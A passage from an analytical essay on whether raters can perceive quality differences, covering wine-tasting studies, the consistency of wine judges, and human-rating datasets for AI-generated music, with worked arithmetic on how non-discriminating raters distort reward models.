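The results also varied from wine to wine. The Wine Gourd (2016), a blog on wine data, reports that tasters beat chance at finding the odd glass for six of 13 types of reserve wine. Those who succeeded clearly preferred a $26 Californian chardonnay to the same maker's $13 version, but they chose a $56 Les Forts de Latour over a $200 Château Latour, both from Bordeaux. That price ratio, 3.57 to 1, was the largest in the experiment, so Goldstein and colleagues are wrong to describe the prices as differing "by an order of magnitude". According to the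 abstract of Weil's *Analysis of Reserve and Regular Bottlings* (2005), preference for the reserve grew as the wine aged, so some of the expensive bottles may have been too young.

This design separates two explanations that Goldstein's ratings can't distinguish. A person who rates cheap and expensive wines alike may be unable to taste the difference, or may taste it and not care. A triangle test lets a researcher estimate how many people belong in each group. Liking a wine is still different from judging its quality, as The Wine Gourd points out, because someone who dislikes opera can recognise a poor opera singer. Weil asked people which wine they preferred, and someone who chose the Les Forts might still have guessed correctly that critics rate the Latour higher.

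The formula assumes that a taster either detects the difference for certain or guesses blindly, when faint impressions probably lie in between. A given value of d could also mean either that some people always detect the difference or that everyone sometimes does. If half the tasters answer correctly, for example, a fixed quarter of them may always detect the difference while the rest never do, in which case about 25% will get five tests in a row right. If everyone instead detects it a quarter of the time, only 3% will. Weil gave each person between one and three pairs at a sitting, too few to distinguish these cases. The estimates for single pairs are also imprecise. With 60 tasters and 50% correct, d could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

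### Whether professional judges repeat their own scores

Weil also tested wine professionals on one pair of Bordeaux wines, and they identified the odd glass only slightly more often than the amateurs did. Better evidence on professionals comes from competitions, where organisers can serve judges the same wine several times without telling them.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports four years of tests of whether expert judges rated the same wine consistently. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% placed all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold.

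In a second paper, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum standard based on Cohen's weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. The unweighted version is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge who repeats an award 70% of the time, when chance would give 40%, has a kappa of 0.5. Weighted kappa counts a change from silver to bronze as a smaller error than a change from gold to bronze. Hodgson suggested requiring a score of at least 0.7, which fewer than 30% of judges reached in each of two studies.

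Experienced tasters can be inconsistent. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2014) devised a test based on whether a judge gives identical wines similar awards. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had worked in the wine business for years. The California State Fair used to require a qualification exam designed to measure consistency. In *Observations on Wine Judging*, its former chief judge, Pucilowski (2019), told fellow judges that eight to ten years of testing had shown that none of them, himself included, were that consistent.

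These results don't show that most judges can't tell wines apart. A judge working through 30 wines may tire or compare each wine with the one before it, and if many entries are about equally good, a small change in the score will change the medal. Hodgson's judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked. Bodington's (2025) "vinegar axiom" in *Wine Stars & Bars* is that even a low-skill judge can tell that a glass of vinegar is worse than the other wines, so a judge who can't tell a silver-medal wine from a gold may still be able to weed out faulty bottles. Large errors are also easier to detect in singing, where far more listeners notice a 100-cent pitch error than a 10-cent one.

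A group of wine enthusiasts at Princeton University holds regular blind tastings. Axios' *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (2025) reports that the members know which wines are on the table but not which is which. Malkiel (2024) analysed the tastings in *Tastings at Tea Time* and, according to Bodington, found little agreement among the members' rankings. As with Goldstein's volunteers, that could mean that the members can't tell the wines apart or that they like different things.

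### Models that treat some judges as random

Bodington, a consultant who has written several papers on wine scoring, tries to sort judges using statistics alone. He found in an earlier survey that about 10% of wine judges give scores indistinguishable from random ones. He argues that such a judge is in effect a random number generator and should have no influence on the result.

In *Evaluating Wine-Tasting Results and Randomness with a Mixture of Rank Preference Models*, Bodington (2015) proposed a mixture model built on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. Each wine has a strength. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to strength, then picks the next from the wines that remain, and so on. If wines A, B and C have strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of the order A, B, C is

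0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30

A judge ranking at random produces each of the six possible orders with probability 1/6, or 0.17. In simplified form, a mixture model assumes that a share π of the rankings are random and the rest follow the common strengths:

P(ranking) = (1 − π) × P(ranking under Plackett–Luce) + π × 1/(number of possible rankings)

The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each ranking is to be random and re-estimating the strengths, giving less weight to rankings that are more likely to be random. Suppose that 20% of judges are random. A judge who ranks the wines A, B, C then has a 12% chance of being random, and a judge who ranks them C, B, A has a 36% chance. So even a judge who reverses the common order is more likely than not to be following it, with some noise. Three wines are too few to identify a random judge, and a longer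 list gives the model more information.

Judges with unusual but stable taste are harder to classify. Someone who prefers light, sour wines may rank ten wines in nearly the reverse of the common order, and do so again the next day. A model with only two categories has no suitable one for that person. *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) added a third category for idiosyncratic scoring and drew on data in which judges had unknowingly scored the same wine more than once. Repeated scores make it possible to distinguish unusual taste from guessing, because only a judge with stable taste will produce the same order again.

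Without repeats, it is easy to dismiss the wrong person. Bodington's 2025 paper re-examines the white wine scores from the 1976 "Judgment of Paris", a contest between French and Californian wines, and suggests excluding judges whose scores don't correlate with anyone else's. He reports that the lowest correlations were those of the two organisers, Patricia Gallagher and Steven Spurrier, whose scores were left out of the official result. But in his figures, Gallagher's scores correlated at 0.70 and 0.62 with those of two official judges, and she agreed with the rest of the group slightly more on average than the official judge Michel Dovaz did. High correlations can also mislead. Two other judges' scores correlated at 1.00, but Bodington notes that the judges reportedly talked while scoring.

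Choosing a different model can also change the winner. California's Chateau Montelena came first on points in Paris, but the judges disagreed sharply about it. When Bodington fitted a plain Plackett–Luce model, France's Meursault Charmes moved ahead, with a 27% chance of being a judge's top choice against 24% for Montelena. With so few judges, a three-percentage-point lead is weak grounds for changing the result.

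### Acquired taste or inborn ability

Goldstein and colleagues end by asking what causes the gap between trained and untrained tasters. Training may change what people like, or people with better palates may be more likely to take wine courses.

The available evidence fits inborn ability less well. The untrained tasters' negative slope suggests that some of them could taste what they were rejecting. UC Davis, a University of California campus with a large wine department, summarises a study that tested people separately on wine knowledge and sensory acuity and found only a weak correlation between the two. The correlation would probably be stronger if people with sharper senses were more likely to take wine courses, or if the courses sharpened people's senses.

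Capehart (2019), in *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, reanalysed another team's data on whether training makes blind tasters more accurate. He found small effects, which are probably inflated because the analysis did not correct for the kind of person who signs up for training. He adds that training may work only as a selection device. This supports self-selection as an explanation for any difference in accuracy between trained and untrained tasters, though the difference is small.

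These results don't establish that training changes taste. People who already enjoy the style of expensive wines may be the ones who enrol, in which case they select themselves by liking, not ability. Inborn deficits such as insensitivity to PROP could also contribute, and neither Goldstein nor Weil tested for them.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of untrained volunteers to a wine course and have the other half drink the same wines without instruction. Everyone would take triangle tests and rate wines blind before and after. If training changes taste, the students' ratings should shift towards expensive wines while their triangle scores stay level with the control group's. If it sharpens perception, their triangle scores should rise as well. If the gap comes entirely from self-selection, neither should change, and people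 who chose to enrol in a course should already differ from the volunteers before their first lesson.

The researchers should also ask tasters how much they enjoyed each wine and, separately, how highly a critic would rate it. Otherwise students might report what they had learned to call good, and the researchers would mistake this for a change in what the students enjoy. Such a trial is feasible. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct, which corresponds to a rise in d from 25% to 40%, would take nearly 400 triangle tests in each group. Forty people per group taking ten tests each would be enough, though the trial would need more people if some are consistently better tasters than others.

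## What datasets of ratings for AI-generated music and sound show

Ratings of AI-generated music and sound come from groups as different as three experts who each scored 4,200 clips and website users who cast hundreds of thousands of anonymous votes. Researchers have recorded what these people chose and sometimes how long they listened, but much less about what they can hear.

### MusicRL: users trained the model and other people judged it

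*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) was the first project to train a music generator on human feedback at scale. The researchers put an existing Google generator, MusicLM, on a public website. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the better one. The site didn't say what to listen for, because the researchers wanted votes to reflect each user's overall taste. They kept only votes from users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

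The researchers trained a reward model on 285,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 15,000, where it picked the user's favourite 60% of the time. Members of the team voted on 156 of the pairs themselves and also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Cideron and colleagues take this as a sign of how subjective music is, since people comparing text summaries agree on 73–77% of pairs.

The two figures don't establish that the reward model had learned everything there was to learn. If 72% of people prefer one of the clips in every pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60, and a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches 72% of votes. If everyone instead agrees on a fifth of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, two people still agree 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), but no model can match more than 60% of votes. So the best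 possible reward model might score anywhere from 60% to 72%. With only 156 pairs, the agreement figure itself could plausibly be as low as 52% or as high as 68%.

Like song A's 60 votes, a 72–28 split could also come from a mix of raters who hear a difference and raters who guess. If everyone who hears the difference prefers the same clip, they would make up 44% of the raters.

Cideron and colleagues examined what drove users' preferences. An automatic score for how well a clip matched its prompt predicted the preferred clip 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A model trained to predict acoustic quality did slightly better, at 53.3%. When the reward model received only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%, so something in the longer stretch of music mattered. The researchers call this remaining influence musicality. The label is reasonable, but it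 covers everything that two imperfect measures missed, which could include tuning, melody and a preference for particular instruments.

The team used different raters to judge the finished models, selecting people who had spent more than six years listening to varied styles and who were fluent in written English. Three raters compared each pair of clips, across 101 prompts. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model trained on users' votes to the original MusicLM 74% of the time. The figure was 83% for a model trained on prompt matching and acoustic quality, and 87% for a model trained on all three signals.

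Cideron and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and call it a "population gap", since general users supplied the feedback but selected raters assessed the result. This is a little awkward because they argue in their appendix for using users' votes, saying that paid raters often come from other countries, have different motives and need instructions. They suggest that future work should measure improvement from the users' perspective.

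The 74% figure therefore shows that experienced listeners liked what the users' votes had produced. This is some evidence that the two groups want similar things, at least when the starting point is weak (MusicLM averaged 3.07 out of 5). It wouldn't reveal a fault that both groups miss. If the users couldn't hear that a voice was 50 cents flat, their votes wouldn't discourage flat singing, and the selected raters would notice the problem only if they could hear the difference themselves. Six years of varied listening doesn't guarantee that they can, since a few people with amusia also listen to music a lot.

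### AudioEval: experts and non-experts on the same clips

*AudioEval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps expert and non-expert ratings separate for 4,200 clips from 24 systems that generate sound from text. Many of the clips are everyday sounds, from prompts such as thunder with gentle rain, rather than music. Three experts and three non-experts scored each clip from 1 to 10 on enjoyment, usefulness, complexity, production quality and match to the prompt, for a total of 126,000 ratings.

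There were only three experts, so each scored every clip. Nine non-experts shared the other half of the work. All raters completed training and a qualification phase, and they scored at most 50 clips per session. The researchers occasionally repeated a clip and discarded both responses if a rater's two scores on any dimension differed by more than two points. This check catches people who click at random, but a rater who gave every clip a 7 would pass it.

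The non-experts generally gave higher scores than the experts, especially for enjoyment, usefulness and match to the prompt. Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two groups' scores, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they didn't do so at all. For individual clips, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the dimension. When they averaged each system's scores over all its clips, the correlation was above 0.66 on every dimension.

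Why are the system figures higher? Suppose two systems produce two clips each:

| Clip | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| System X, clip 1 | 8 | 4 |
| System X, clip 2 | 4 | 8 |
| System Y, clip 1 | 5 | 1 |
| System Y, clip 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both groups give X an average of 6 and Y an average of 3, so they agree completely about the systems. But within each system they prefer opposite clips, and the correlation between their ratings across the four clips is −0.28. Averaging cancels disagreements that go in opposite directions on different clips.

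System averages are enough for someone deciding which generator to buy. But a reward model is trained on individual clips or pairs, where the correlations between experts' and non-experts' scores are lower, so training on the experts' scores would produce a noticeably different model from training on the non-experts'.

Averaging ratings by system should have removed more of the disagreement between the two groups than it did. If the groups differed only by noise that was independent from clip to clip, a clip correlation of 0.4 would mean that the noise variance was 1.5 times the variance the groups shared. Averaging 175 clips, the mean number per system, would divide the noise variance by 175 and raise the correlation to 1 / (1 + 1.5/175), or 0.99. The lowest system correlation was about 0.66. Part of the shortfall may come from systems with few clips, because 11 of the 24 systems supplied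 at most 840 of the 4,200 clips between them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the two groups consistently favoured different systems on at least one dimension.

### What three experts can establish

These differences could reflect age or generation as easily as training. The three experts are all women aged 39 to 43 who studied music performance or music education. The nine non-experts are men and women aged 20 to 26 with backgrounds such as business English, robotics and interior design. A degree in music performance also may not help much in judging non-musical sounds such as squealing tyres.

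Even with perfectly matched groups, three people would be a very small sample. Suppose individuals' generosity varies with a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. The average of three people would then often differ from the average of nine by more than half a point by chance, and only a gap of about 1.5 points would be good evidence that experts and non-experts differ in general. Adding clips doesn't help, because a strict expert is strict on all 4,200 of them. The three psychiatrists who scored mental-health responses each had a different but coherent philosophy, and three musicians may too.

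AudioEval can therefore establish what these three experts thought of these clips, in great detail. It says much less about experts as a class.

The clip correlations also need a comparison that Wang and colleagues don't report, namely how closely raters agreed within each group. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k such raters:

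k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and k = 3, this gives 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. So two groups of three raters drawn from the same pool, with no difference in expertise, would show about the same clip correlation as AudioEval's experts and non-experts. The reported range of 0.37 to 0.57 might reflect a real expertise gap or just the noise from having only three raters per group.

The same formula gives the number of raters needed for a stable average. If two raters typically correlate at 0.5, the average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.9. If they correlate at 0.25, it takes 27 raters to reach the same reliability. *AudioEval* lists eight raters per clip for a well-known dataset of synthetic speech and ten for a dataset of natural recordings, but only four or five for two datasets of generated music. Music is, if anything, harder to rate reliably, because people's tastes in it vary more.

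An average rating can be stable and still be wrong. If nine raters all fail to notice that the singer in song A is flat, another nine like them would give the song about the same average score.

Wang and colleagues offer one perceptual explanation. They trained a model to predict both groups' scores, and its errors on production quality were larger for the experts and varied more with the type of sound. They suggest that non-experts listen for broad cues such as obvious noise, while experts also use finer cues that depend on the material. This fits the singing study in which untrained listeners counted fewer kinds of fault. But the model's predictions of production quality correlated about equally well with both groups' scores (0.73 for experts and 0.74 for non-experts). If the experts simply spread their scores over more of the scale, the model would be expected to make larger errors on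 their scores even with the same correlation.

### Who rated the music in the other datasets

Other datasets differ in how the researchers found their raters and in how much they wrote down about them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose raters with musical training for *MusicEval*. Two teachers and 12 students from conservatories scored 2,748 clips generated by 31 models. Five raters scored each clip for overall musical impression and for match to the prompt. The researchers used only pop and classical music because they expected most professional evaluators to know these styles best. They also hid recordings by human musicians among the clips, and discarded the scores of any rater who gave one of these recordings less than 3 out of 5 or gave two identical clips very different scores.

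Liu and colleagues converted every clip to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second. This removes the stereo image and all sound above 8,000 Hz, where much of the shimmer of cymbals lies. If the raters listened to these versions, even a conservatory teacher couldn't have judged either feature.

SongEval, which Yao and colleagues released in 2025, contains 2,399 whole songs that average about three and a half minutes. Four raters scored each song on coherence, memorability, naturalness, clarity and overall musicality. A later review of such datasets groups SongEval with those that experts rated.

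*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) describes MusicPrefs, a dataset of ratings by nine paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared 2,520 pairs of instrumental clips from seven generators, and each worker supplied between 3% and 16% of the votes. For each pair, they chose the clip with better fidelity (does it sound like a walkie-talkie or a studio?) and, separately, the more musical one, with ties allowed on both questions. The two answers matched in only 61% of pairs, so a single vote would have blurred the difference between fidelity and musicality. For example, Stable Audio Open ranked fourth of the seven generators for fidelity but sixth for musicality, while MusicLDM ranked sixth for fidelity and third for musicality.

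*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) went back to volunteers. Anyone can type a prompt on its website, hear two tracks and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The researchers expect the visitors to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts. Visitors can vote once they have heard four seconds of each track. To encourage decisive votes, the site lets them download the track they prefer, which gives someone who hears no difference a reason to choose one instead of voting for a tie.

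In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), Ma, Xia and colleagues describe a newer dataset, CMI-Pref, with 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 models. Some prompts include lyrics or a reference recording as well as text. The researchers call their 31 annotators experts. For each pair, an annotator chose the more musical clip and the one that followed the prompt better, gave a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each choice, and wrote a reason.

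| Dataset | Raters, and what the researchers report about them | Ratings per clip or pair |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL | Website users who had played both clips | 1 |
| AudioEval | 3 people trained in music and 9 who were not; age, sex and education | 6 |
| MusicEval | 2 conservatory teachers and 12 students | 5 |
| SongEval | Experts | 4 |
| MusicPrefs | 9 crowdworkers who passed a qualification task | 1 (3 for 126 pairs) |
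| Music Arena | Website users; listening times and an anonymous code that links one person's votes | 1 |
| CMI-Pref | 31 annotators described as experts; listening times and confidence | 1 for most pairs |

Listening times suggest that raters might also miss faults because they don't hear the whole clip. CMI-Pref's annotators played each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds, although the median clip lasted 30 seconds and many were far longer. Most of them decided before the end. In a sample vote that Kim and colleagues publish from Music Arena, the user chose a track lasting more than three minutes after playing about 49 seconds of it. Such a listener would miss a singer drifting into a different key in the second verse, however good their sense of pitch. An annotator who has heard enough to form an overall opinion may see no reason to continue, so stopping early isn't quite inattention.

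### How far individual raters agree

Ma and colleagues give the clearest figures on agreement. Where two or more annotators had judged the same pair, they chose the same clip as more musical 72.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.45. On which clip better followed the prompt, agreement was 69.1% and alpha was 0.38. When annotators relabeled the 500 test pairs, their musicality labels matched the originals 75.2% of the time.

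Their own reward model matched the musicality labels on those test pairs 78.2% of the time, slightly more often than a second person did. A model can outscore a single person because it can average out the quirks of individual annotators. By the reasoning used for MusicRL, if people agree with each other 75% of the time, a perfect model of the majority could score up to about 85%. TuneJury's 70.9% on its own held-out pairs isn't directly comparable with the 78.2%, because any model will score higher on easier pairs.

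The agreement figures for MusicPrefs are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Huang and colleagues collected votes from two additional people on 126 pairs and report a "true majority" in 88% of cases for musicality and 76% for fidelity. They discarded ties and counted how often at least two of the remaining votes agreed. Three votes for A or B always include two that agree, so this measure is high even when people guess.

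How high? For fidelity, raters declared a tie 25% of the time. If ties fall at random, 42% of pairs will have three usable votes and another 42% will have two. The pairs with three votes always produce a majority, and coin flips would produce one in half of the pairs with two. Guessing would therefore give a "true majority" in 75% of the pairs that count, against the reported 76%. For musicality, where ties made up 19% of votes, guessing would give 79%, against the reported 88%. So the raters did agree on musicality more than chance would predict, but the fidelity figure is no evidence of agreement at all. (It isn't evidence of pure guessing either, because about 106 pairs leave a margin of eight points each way.)

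Yet the fidelity votes distinguish the systems. Huang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry scores imply that the largest MusicGen model would beat AudioLDM2 on fidelity in about 70% of decided votes. As in AudioEval, raters who disagree about individual clips can still produce a usable ranking of systems.

### MusicPrefs votes and Audiobox Aesthetics scores

Another way to check a set of ratings is to compare it with ratings from another source. In *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the MusicPrefs votes with scores from Audiobox Aesthetics, a group of models that Meta trained to predict human scores for enjoyment, usefulness, complexity and production quality. The training scores came from 158 raters who had passed a qualification programme. For each MusicPrefs pair, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the crowdworker had chosen the clip with the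 higher Audiobox score.

| Audiobox score | Matches the musicality vote | Matches the fidelity vote |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| Usefulness | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Complexity | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| Production quality | 59.6% | 59.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as very poor agreement, since guessing would score 50%. That description is fair for complexity, and raters judging fidelity even tended to pick the less complex clip. The other three scores match the raters' choices more often. With about 2,000 votes, 62.3% is far beyond what chance would produce, and it is slightly above the 60% that MusicRL's reward model reached on the votes it was built to predict.

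Audiobox's scores are a model's predictions, although the paper presents the comparison as one between two groups of humans. A mismatch could mean that Meta's 158 raters and the nine crowdworkers wanted different things, that the model had learned its own raters' views imperfectly, or that it performed poorly on audio from these generators. Noise in the crowdworkers' votes would also reduce agreement, and the fidelity votes were clearly very noisy.

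Later results suggest that Audiobox doesn't always conflict with human listeners. Ma and colleagues tested the same four scores on newer votes and found that the scores matched 59–68% of Music Arena preferences and 59–74% of CMI-Pref's musicality labels. The newer datasets include much stronger generators alongside weak ones, so more of their pairs probably have an obvious winner. For Music Arena, Ma and colleagues also discarded failed generations and every vote for a tie or "both are bad", which left 1,340 of 2,800 records. Dropping ties is common, but it removes people who reported that they couldn't choose while keeping those who guessed instead.

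AudioEval shows that Audiobox's apparent accuracy depends on whose ratings it is compared with. Its enjoyment score correlated at 0.53 with the experts' enjoyment ratings but only 0.26 with the non-experts'. For usefulness, the correlation was lower with experts (0.22) than with non-experts (0.36). The same caution applies to AI judges tested against MusicEval's scores, because a good result there means agreement with 14 people from conservatories.

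### Did anyone test the raters' pitch perception?

Cideron and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in *Music Arena* report no test of raters' hearing or pitch perception. Huang and colleagues' nine crowdworkers all got perfect scores on a qualification task borrowed from an earlier project, but the paper doesn't describe the task, so it's unclear whether it involved pitch. Calling the raters for SongEval and CMI-Pref "expert" doesn't establish that they perceive pitch well. Musical training makes good pitch perception more likely, but one of the flute-playing twins had amusia despite four years of lessons.

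One rater can strongly affect a small panel's results. If 1.5% to 4% of people have amusia, a random group of nine has a 13% to 31% chance of including at least one of them. That estimate applies to AudioEval's non-experts and, unless the qualification task screened such people out, to MusicPrefs, where the busiest rater cast 16% of the votes. Milder perceptual limits are much more common, as the mistuning test showed, so a typical panel of untrained raters will include several people who would miss the flat voice in song A.

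None of this shows that poor pitch perception caused the disagreements in these datasets. In AudioEval it can't explain much, because pitch hardly matters for sounds such as rain. In the music datasets it might explain some of the disagreement, but so might taste, short listening times and different ideas of what "musical" means. The quality checks mainly catch inattention, so a rater with amusia who judged every clip by its production could pass them.

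It would be just as unsafe to conclude from agreement that raters heard all the relevant flaws. When 72% of CMI-Pref's votes agree, some of that agreement may come from people who all noticed a thin mix but missed the tuning problems.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to play raters pairs of clips that differ only in pitch and check whether those who fail the test account for the disagreement. Huang and colleagues made somewhat similar clips and used them to test automatic measures of music quality. They took music stored as individual notes and altered a growing share of the notes, from none to half, moving each altered note by up to six semitones in pitch and 0.2 seconds in time. One standard measure, the original form of the Fréchet Audio Distance, tended to rank the more damaged music as better. Huang and colleagues don't report playing the clips to their nine raters.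 A test of pitch perception would need fixed timing and mostly much smaller pitch shifts, since nearly everyone without amusia would notice a shift of several semitones.

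## How raters who miss a difference distort pooled preferences

Raters for the music datasets were rarely tested on what they could hear, so nobody knows how much non-discriminators changed the results. Arithmetic can show how much they could have changed them, depending on what share of the votes they cast and what they do when they can't hear the difference.

### When non-discriminators guess

Suppose that 80% of the people who can hear a difference between two songs prefer the better one. ("Better" here means better on the quality the developer wants to measure, such as tuning.) A share q of the votes comes from non-discriminators, who choose at random. The better song then receives

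0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.8 − 0.3q

If q is 4%, the upper end of the usual estimates for amusia, the better song gets 78.8% of the votes. If q is 60%, it gets 62%. It stays ahead unless everyone guesses, so with enough votes the developer will still get the right order.

Guessing raises the number of votes needed. The better song's lead over an even split is 0.3 × (1 − q), and the random error in a vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. The votes required therefore grow roughly as 1/(1 − q)², so halving the lead roughly quadruples them. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a developer needs about 19 votes if everyone can hear the difference, 21 if q is 4%, 42 if q is 30%, 134 if q is 60% and 2,200 if q is 90%.

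### When they follow another cue

The woman with amusia who chose song A went by the production instead of guessing. Suppose that all the non-discriminators do this, and that the better-tuned song has the thinner production, so they choose it only 30% of the time. Its share of the votes becomes

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.8 − 0.5q

The better song's expected share of the vote is 78% at q = 4% and 65% at q = 30%. At q = 60% the songs tie. Above that, the worse song wins, and more votes only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. At q = 80%, a majority of three randomly chosen raters picks the better song 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 2% of the time.

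The 60% crossover depends on the numbers in the example. If discriminators choose the better song with probability 0.5 + a and the others choose it with probability 0.5 − b, the order reverses once q, the share of non-discriminators, exceeds a/(a + b). If a more misleading cue makes non-discriminators choose the better song only 10% of the time, the crossover falls to 43%. With the original cue, but with discriminators who choose the better song only 60% of the time, it falls to 33%.

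A cue can distort pooled preferences even if it isn't misleading on average. If tuning and production are unrelated across a dataset, raters who judge by production will pick the better-tuned song in half of the pairs, so their overall accuracy can't distinguish them from raters who guess. Random guesses cancel out, but votes based on production lead the reward model to give production more weight than people who hear both qualities would.

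### Small panels

Many datasets rely on about three raters per item. If each rater independently has a chance q of being a non-discriminator, the chance that at least two of the three are is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

The table gives this figure and the chance that a majority of the panel picks the better song, again using 80%, 50% and 30%.

| Non-discriminators (q) | At least two of three can't hear the difference | Majority is right if they guess | Majority is right if they follow the other cue |
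|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 88% | 88% |
| 30% | 22% | 80% | 72% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 50% |

The effect of non-discriminators depends on whether the panel changes from item to item. If q is 4% and each of 4,200 clips gets a fresh panel of three, about 20 clips would have a panel in which non-discriminators were the majority. If the same three people rate everything, as AudioEval's experts did, there is a 0.5% chance that every clip has such a panel, and otherwise none does.

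A theoretical result supports spreading the work among more raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training votes can differ from its error on the whole population. One part of the bound comes from differences between raters, and it shrinks only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed number of votes, the bound is lowest when each vote comes from a newly drawn rater.

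### When amusia matters and when ordinary hearing matters more

Amusia hardly matters in a large pool of raters. Even if 4% of the voters always chose the worse song, they would reverse the result only if fewer than 52.1% of the others preferred the better one. Amusia matters more when one person casts many of the votes, because q is a share of votes, not people. The busiest of the nine crowdworkers for MusicPrefs cast 16% of the votes. If that person had amusia, q would be at least 16% for the whole dataset.

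The limits of ordinary listeners matter far more. Interpolating between the mistuning test's results for 10 and 100 cents suggests that about 65% of listeners would have picked out a voice that was 50 cents off. Since guessing gives 50%, this implies that about 30% would have heard the fault and 70% would have guessed. The median threshold of 55 cents in the same study suggests that slightly more than half would miss it. For song A, q is therefore probably between 50% and 70%, a range that includes the crossover in the example. It may be even higher in practice, because listeners in the test were told to listen for tuning and people voting on a preference aren't.

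Written answers may have a gap of similar size. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that scores from ordinary annotators were about 70% consistent with those of domain experts, and scores from AI annotators about 64%. If annotators were choosing between two answers, the experts were always right, and every disagreement came from guessing, q would be 60% for the human annotators. The true share is probably lower, because experts also make mistakes and annotators may have different tastes, but it would have to be far lower to be comparable with the rate of amusia.

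### How guessing compresses scores

Guessing also changes the size of the scores that a Bradley–Terry model can recover. Even if everyone who hears the difference prefers the better song, half of the guessers vote against it, so its share of the votes can't exceed 1 − q/2. The largest lead that the model can infer from votes on that pair is therefore

ln((1 − q/2) / (q/2)) = ln((2 − q)/q)

| True lead | Votes for the better song without guessers | Fitted lead, q = 4% | Fitted lead, q = 30% | Fitted lead, q = 60% |
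|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.66 | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 3.61 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3.89 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

At q = 60%, a fault that discriminators find bad and one that they find unbearable look almost the same.

This compression can reverse a trade-off between two qualities, although guessing never reverses the order of a single pair. Suppose good tuning gives a song a lead of 3 and full production gives it a lead of 1, so discriminators would choose a thin song that is in tune over a full one that is flat. The developer collects votes on pairs that differ only in tuning and on pairs that differ only in production. Everyone hears the production, so its lead stays at 1. But 60% of raters guess about the tuning, so its lead shrinks to 0.76. A reward model that adds the two leads will therefore score the flat song higher.

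The compressed scores are also inconsistent with each other. If three songs are spaced 3 points apart and q = 60%, votes on neighbouring songs imply a lead of 0.76 for each pair, which puts the best song 1.52 ahead of the worst. Direct votes between the best and the worst imply a lead of only 0.84. No single set of scores reproduces all three results, so the fitted scores have to be a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that one Bradley–Terry model can't always represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model.

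### The compromise is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. Whether a rater can hear pitch is another example. They proved that when the data contain hidden context, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count. This count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that an item beats the other items. The theorem assumes unlimited votes on pairs drawn evenly from all the items, and a model that can give each item any score.

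The reason is how the model is fitted to the votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that maximising the probability of the votes makes each item's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. The model's predictions don't have to match the result for any particular pair.

For example, suppose a third song, C, is as flat as song A, and its production is less polished than A's but fuller than song B's. Of 100 raters, 55 can hear the tuning and rank the songs B, A, C. The other 45 judge by production and rank them A, C, B.

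| Song | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flat, full) | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| B (in tune, thin) | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| C (flat, less full) | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

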